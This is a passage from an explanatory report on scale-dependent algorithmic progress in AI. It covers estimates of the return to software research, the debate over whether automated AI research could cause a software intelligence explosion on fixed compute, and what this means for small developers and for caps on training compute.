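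capability = A·T.

Their alternative is

capability = min(A, T)·T,

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Capability here is an index that would rise in proportion to training compute if algorithms never changed. In the alternative, better algorithms help only while A is below T. After that, capability stays at T² until training compute grows. Cunningham and colleagues offer this as an extreme case of algorithms that favour large scale.

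Suppose A and T both start at 1. Algorithms first improve tenfold while training compute stays fixed, and then training compute also grows tenfold.

| Stage | A·T | min(A, T)·T |
|---|---|---|
| Start: A = 1, T = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Better algorithms: A = 10, T = 1 | 10 | 1 |
| More compute as well: A = 10, T = 10 | 100 | 100 |

With the product formula, the better algorithms immediately raise capability tenfold. With the capped formula, they have no effect until compute increases, and then capability rises a hundredfold. If A had started at a quarter of T, the same improvement would have raised capability fourfold before reaching the cap.

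Both formulas give 100 at the end, so we could not distinguish them using data from years when algorithms and compute grew in step. Their results differ only if one of the two stops growing, and forecasters want to know what would happen if compute did.

Under the capped formula, growth in compute can again be mistaken for algorithmic progress. If algorithms are already ahead of compute and researchers estimate A by assuming that capability is A times T and dividing by T, their estimate will grow exactly as fast as training compute, even if algorithms don't improve.

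Real algorithms probably fall between the two formulas. Replacing LSTMs with transformers helped even at small budgets, and the gain grew with compute. The capped formula would not allow the gain at small budgets once A had reached T.

The choice of formula affects Cunningham and colleagues' calculation of whether AI progress could accelerate without growth in human labour or training compute. Their condition is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1. The first is the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort, and they put it at about 1. The second is how much one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research effort. The third is how many points the index gains per unit increase in the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, which they put at 6.5.

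The 6.5 comes from a regression of the index on training compute. It applies to algorithms only if A and T affect capability in the same way, as they do in the product. In that case, the condition requires each extra index point to raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the recent figure was at most about 9 percent. They base this limit on a fourfold speed-up reported by Anthropic staff, which they consider too high. If capability responded half as strongly to algorithms as to compute, the threshold would double to 31 percent. Under the capped formula, with algorithms already ahead of compute, no increase in research productivity would be enough.

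### Could automated research speed up progress without more hardware?

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI algorithms, the improved systems do better research, and progress keeps accelerating on a roughly fixed stock of chips. Ho and Whitfill (2025) report in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that experts disagree sharply about whether this could happen. Some expect several years of progress within one year, while others expect a bottleneck to stop the loop.

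Most models of the loop depend on r, the return to software research. Doubling the total research effort to date multiplies algorithmic efficiency by 2^r. Suppose AI does all the research, so that research effort grows in proportion to algorithmic efficiency. Progress then accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. If r is 1.2, doubling the total effort raises efficiency 2.3-fold, which more than doubles the effort available for the next round. If r is 0.8, efficiency rises only 1.7-fold, and the effort available for the next round less than doubles.

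Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the logarithmic growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research inputs, so any error in the measured multiplier causes an error in r. The table shows the result if research inputs triple each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Source of the rate | r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues' results at small scale | 0.37 |
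| 2.5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues' results at frontier scale | 0.83 |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues' historical fit | 1.0 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess for all training | 2.1 |

Gundlach and colleagues infer that limits on compute, whether from energy, chip supply or regulation, could substantially slow algorithmic progress. If training runs stop growing, the advantage of existing scale-dependent algorithms over older ones stops growing too. New algorithms also become harder to find, because an idea that would help only in a larger run may look useless in the runs that researchers can do. The inference is based on pretraining experiments with very small models, which provide little evidence about progress from better data or from reinforcement learning after pretraining.

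Earlier estimates of r used the threefold rate from the 2024 study. In an Epoch AI essay on software progress, Anson Ho now thinks tenfold is closer, which makes an explosion look more likely. Ho says the correction should raise r several-fold, but by the formula above it only about doubles it. An explosion looks less likely, however, because the measured gains include the effect of larger training runs, while models of the explosion credit those gains to research effort. Overall, Ho considers an explosion less likely than before but doesn't rule it out, and gives roughly a 15 percent chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year.

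Ho is cautious partly because the bottleneck may apply less to progress from data. Automated researchers might raise capabilities by building better practice environments for reinforcement learning, without larger pretraining runs. Nobody knows how much this could raise capabilities, and improvements in data may depend on scale too.

James Tillman's August 2026 essay for Forethought argues that scale dependence could support either side. Tillman suggests that each new range of compute makes available a set of algorithms that were useless or undetectable at smaller scales. Past progress would then have depended partly on growth in compute, so progress at a fixed scale should be slower than the historical record suggests. But the record would also be a poorer guide to algorithms at scales researchers haven't yet reached. A software explosion that began once training runs had grown to 10^32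 operations might draw on many algorithms that were unavailable at 10^27. By this argument, the effects of a pause in compute growth could depend heavily on when it came.

Automated researchers may find scale-dependent algorithms especially hard to discover. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast with Tillman and Davidson, considers what such algorithms would mean for AI researchers with small experiment budgets. If a company multiplies its researchers a thousandfold but not its chips, each researcher has a thousandth as much compute for experiments. The researchers could pool their compute for a few large tests, but then most of their ideas would go untested.

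A counterargument is that researchers look for algorithms suited to the compute they expect to have, which economists call directed technical change. Developers kept expanding their training runs, so they had good reason to look for methods that work best at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers facing a long-term compute limit, or an AI system told to improve itself on fixed compute, might find algorithms that make better use of small runs.

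Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives DeepSeek as a possible example. The Chinese company had limited access to hardware, but its releases included algorithms that gave frontier performance without frontier compute. This is only suggestive, because DeepSeek could also learn from the larger models that other companies had already trained. If every developer stopped scaling, there would be no larger models to learn from.

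Training runs can also grow to some extent while the stock of chips stays fixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, with experiments using the rest. A company in that position could expand its largest run severalfold by moving chips from experiments to training, but it could do this only once, and it would give up many of the experiments that lead to new algorithms.

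Progress at small scale may also be faster than the LSTM comparison implies. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Larger training runs cannot explain this, because the target stayed fixed and the runs that reached it got smaller. But training time also falls when chips are faster or engineers use them better, so the number of operations needed may have fallen by less than 700-fold.

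### Davidson's reply

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts that scale dependence inflates estimates of r but argues that the error is probably small. The size of the error depends on how much compute grows between when an algorithm is discovered and when its benefit is measured.

Davidson illustrates the error with invented numbers. A mixture of experts might be 1.1 times as efficient as a dense model at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. Suppose a company discovers the method when its training runs use 10^22 operations, then measures a gain of 4 at 10^25. Most of that gain comes from the thousandfold increase in compute after the discovery. Davidson uses 1.1 for the gain without that increase. If the gain grows as a power of compute, it would be about 1.8 at 10^22, still well below 4.

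But Davidson thinks companies measure progress over much shorter periods. In a second invented example, a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 operations and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 algorithms would take 10^26 operations, according to their scaling curve, so the company records a gain of about 3.3-fold.

Davidson guesses that rumours of tenfold yearly gains inside AI companies come from calculations like this one. The 3.3 figure is too high for predicting an explosion, because the new algorithms had three times as much compute as the old ones. The corrected calculation assumes the 2026 algorithms are trained with the 2025 budget of 10^25 operations. In the example, the old algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match the resulting model, so the gain at constant compute is a factor of 2.5.

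The gap between 3.3 and 2.5 is far smaller than the gap between 4 and 1.1. The yearly comparison is against last year's algorithms, so it leaves out the advantage transformers have been gaining over LSTMs since 2017.

The remaining error matters more the closer r is to 1. If research inputs triple each year, a 3.3-fold gain gives an r of 1.10, above the threshold of 1, while a 2.5-fold gain gives 0.83, below it. If the measured gain were tenfold and inflated by the same proportion, the correction would only lower r from 2.1 to 1.8. Davidson's argument is therefore strongest if algorithmic progress inside companies is as fast as rumoured.

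More frequent measurement would shrink the error further. In the invented example, the gain rises by a third when compute triples. Suppose the algorithm changes that cause this rise are spread evenly over the year and the company compares its algorithms every three months. Each comparison covers about a quarter of the change in algorithms and a quarter of the growth in compute (on a logarithmic scale). Each comparison is off by less than 2 percent, and the total error for the year is about 7 percent instead of 33. A single large change, such as the switch to transformers, would not be spread evenly over the year.

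This defence has two gaps. It concerns measurements that companies make privately, while most published estimates of r use public records covering many years, where the error could be much larger. It also corrects for the compute used to apply an algorithm but not for the compute used to find it. Researchers in 2026 may have discovered their algorithms only because they could run larger experiments than in 2025. In that case, testing those algorithms at the 2025 budget would overstate what the same researchers could have found with constant compute. However, researchers who knew that compute would stay constant might have found different algorithms that did better at that budget.

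Davidson asks AI companies to publish data that would let outsiders assess the size of the problem. The comparison above requires the scaling curve of the old algorithms, the performance of the new model, and the performance of the new algorithms at the old budget. The last is the least likely to exist already, because it requires a large training run that produces no new leading model. A company could use smaller models for the comparison, but would then have to extrapolate to larger ones. Cunningham and colleagues also ask for estimates of algorithmic efficiency at several scales, along with the training compute of recent models and the division of research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems.

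### Recent signs of acceleration

Evidence from late 2026 suggests that AI is already speeding up AI research. The evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who discuss the estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this puts AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

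Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the estimate as strong evidence that full automation of AI research is close, but only moderate evidence that an explosion would follow. An explosion requires the feedback loop to strengthen with compute held fixed, and a speed-up at a company still expanding its compute does not test that directly.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, finds that for capabilities to approach infinity at a finite date, the most extreme outcome, the time taken to go once around the feedback loop would also have to shrink rapidly towards zero. Scale dependence would make this harder, because one way to shorten the loop with a fixed number of chips is to train each new model with less compute, and scale-dependent algorithms lose part of their advantage in smaller runs. Ord also finds that growth can be faster than exponential without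 approaching infinity at a finite date, so a large acceleration would still be possible if this condition were not met.

### Small developers and limits on compute

If algorithmic gains are the same at every scale, they help small developers as much as large ones. The compute needed for any given capability then falls steadily, and many groups will be able to afford a capability in a few years that only a few companies can afford today. For example, Epoch AI suggests that novices could soon afford to train models good enough to help them make biological weapons.

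If the gains grow with scale, large developers benefit more. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for training runs of 10^16 operations, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold in roughly a decade, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to Moore's law over ten years. They put the gain for frontier developers in the tens of thousands, although their reconstruction for 2023 budgets gives 3,360-fold. Small developers can still catch up by training on the outputs of larger models, an effect these figures don't include.

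The same disagreement affects proposals to cap the size of training runs. Tillman discusses a proposed international agreement that would limit runs to 10^24 operations. Its proponents expect the compute needed for a given capability to fall threefold a year. At that rate, a permitted run after five years would match a run of 2.4 × 10^26 operations with the original algorithms. To keep the cap effective, they also propose restricting research on algorithms, which they acknowledge would be controversial.

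Tillman argues that scale dependence weakens the case for the ban, because algorithms would improve more slowly under a cap. At 1.5-fold a year, a run at the limit would match a run of only 7.6 × 10^24 operations after five years. That rate comes from much smaller runs and excludes most progress in data, so it is too uncertain to be the basis for a legal limit. A cap could also raise the rate through directed technical change, by giving every developer a reason to look for algorithms that work well just below the limit.

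Tillman is more sceptical of plans that slow algorithmic research while letting compute grow. One such plan, *AI 2040*, would expand the largest training runs from 10^26 operations to 10^32 by 2035. Larger runs would make improvements that depend on scale easier to notice, even for researchers with poor judgement or clumsy methods. Tillman argues that if nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, someone soon would, because even a badly built one would clearly beat an LSTM at current scales.
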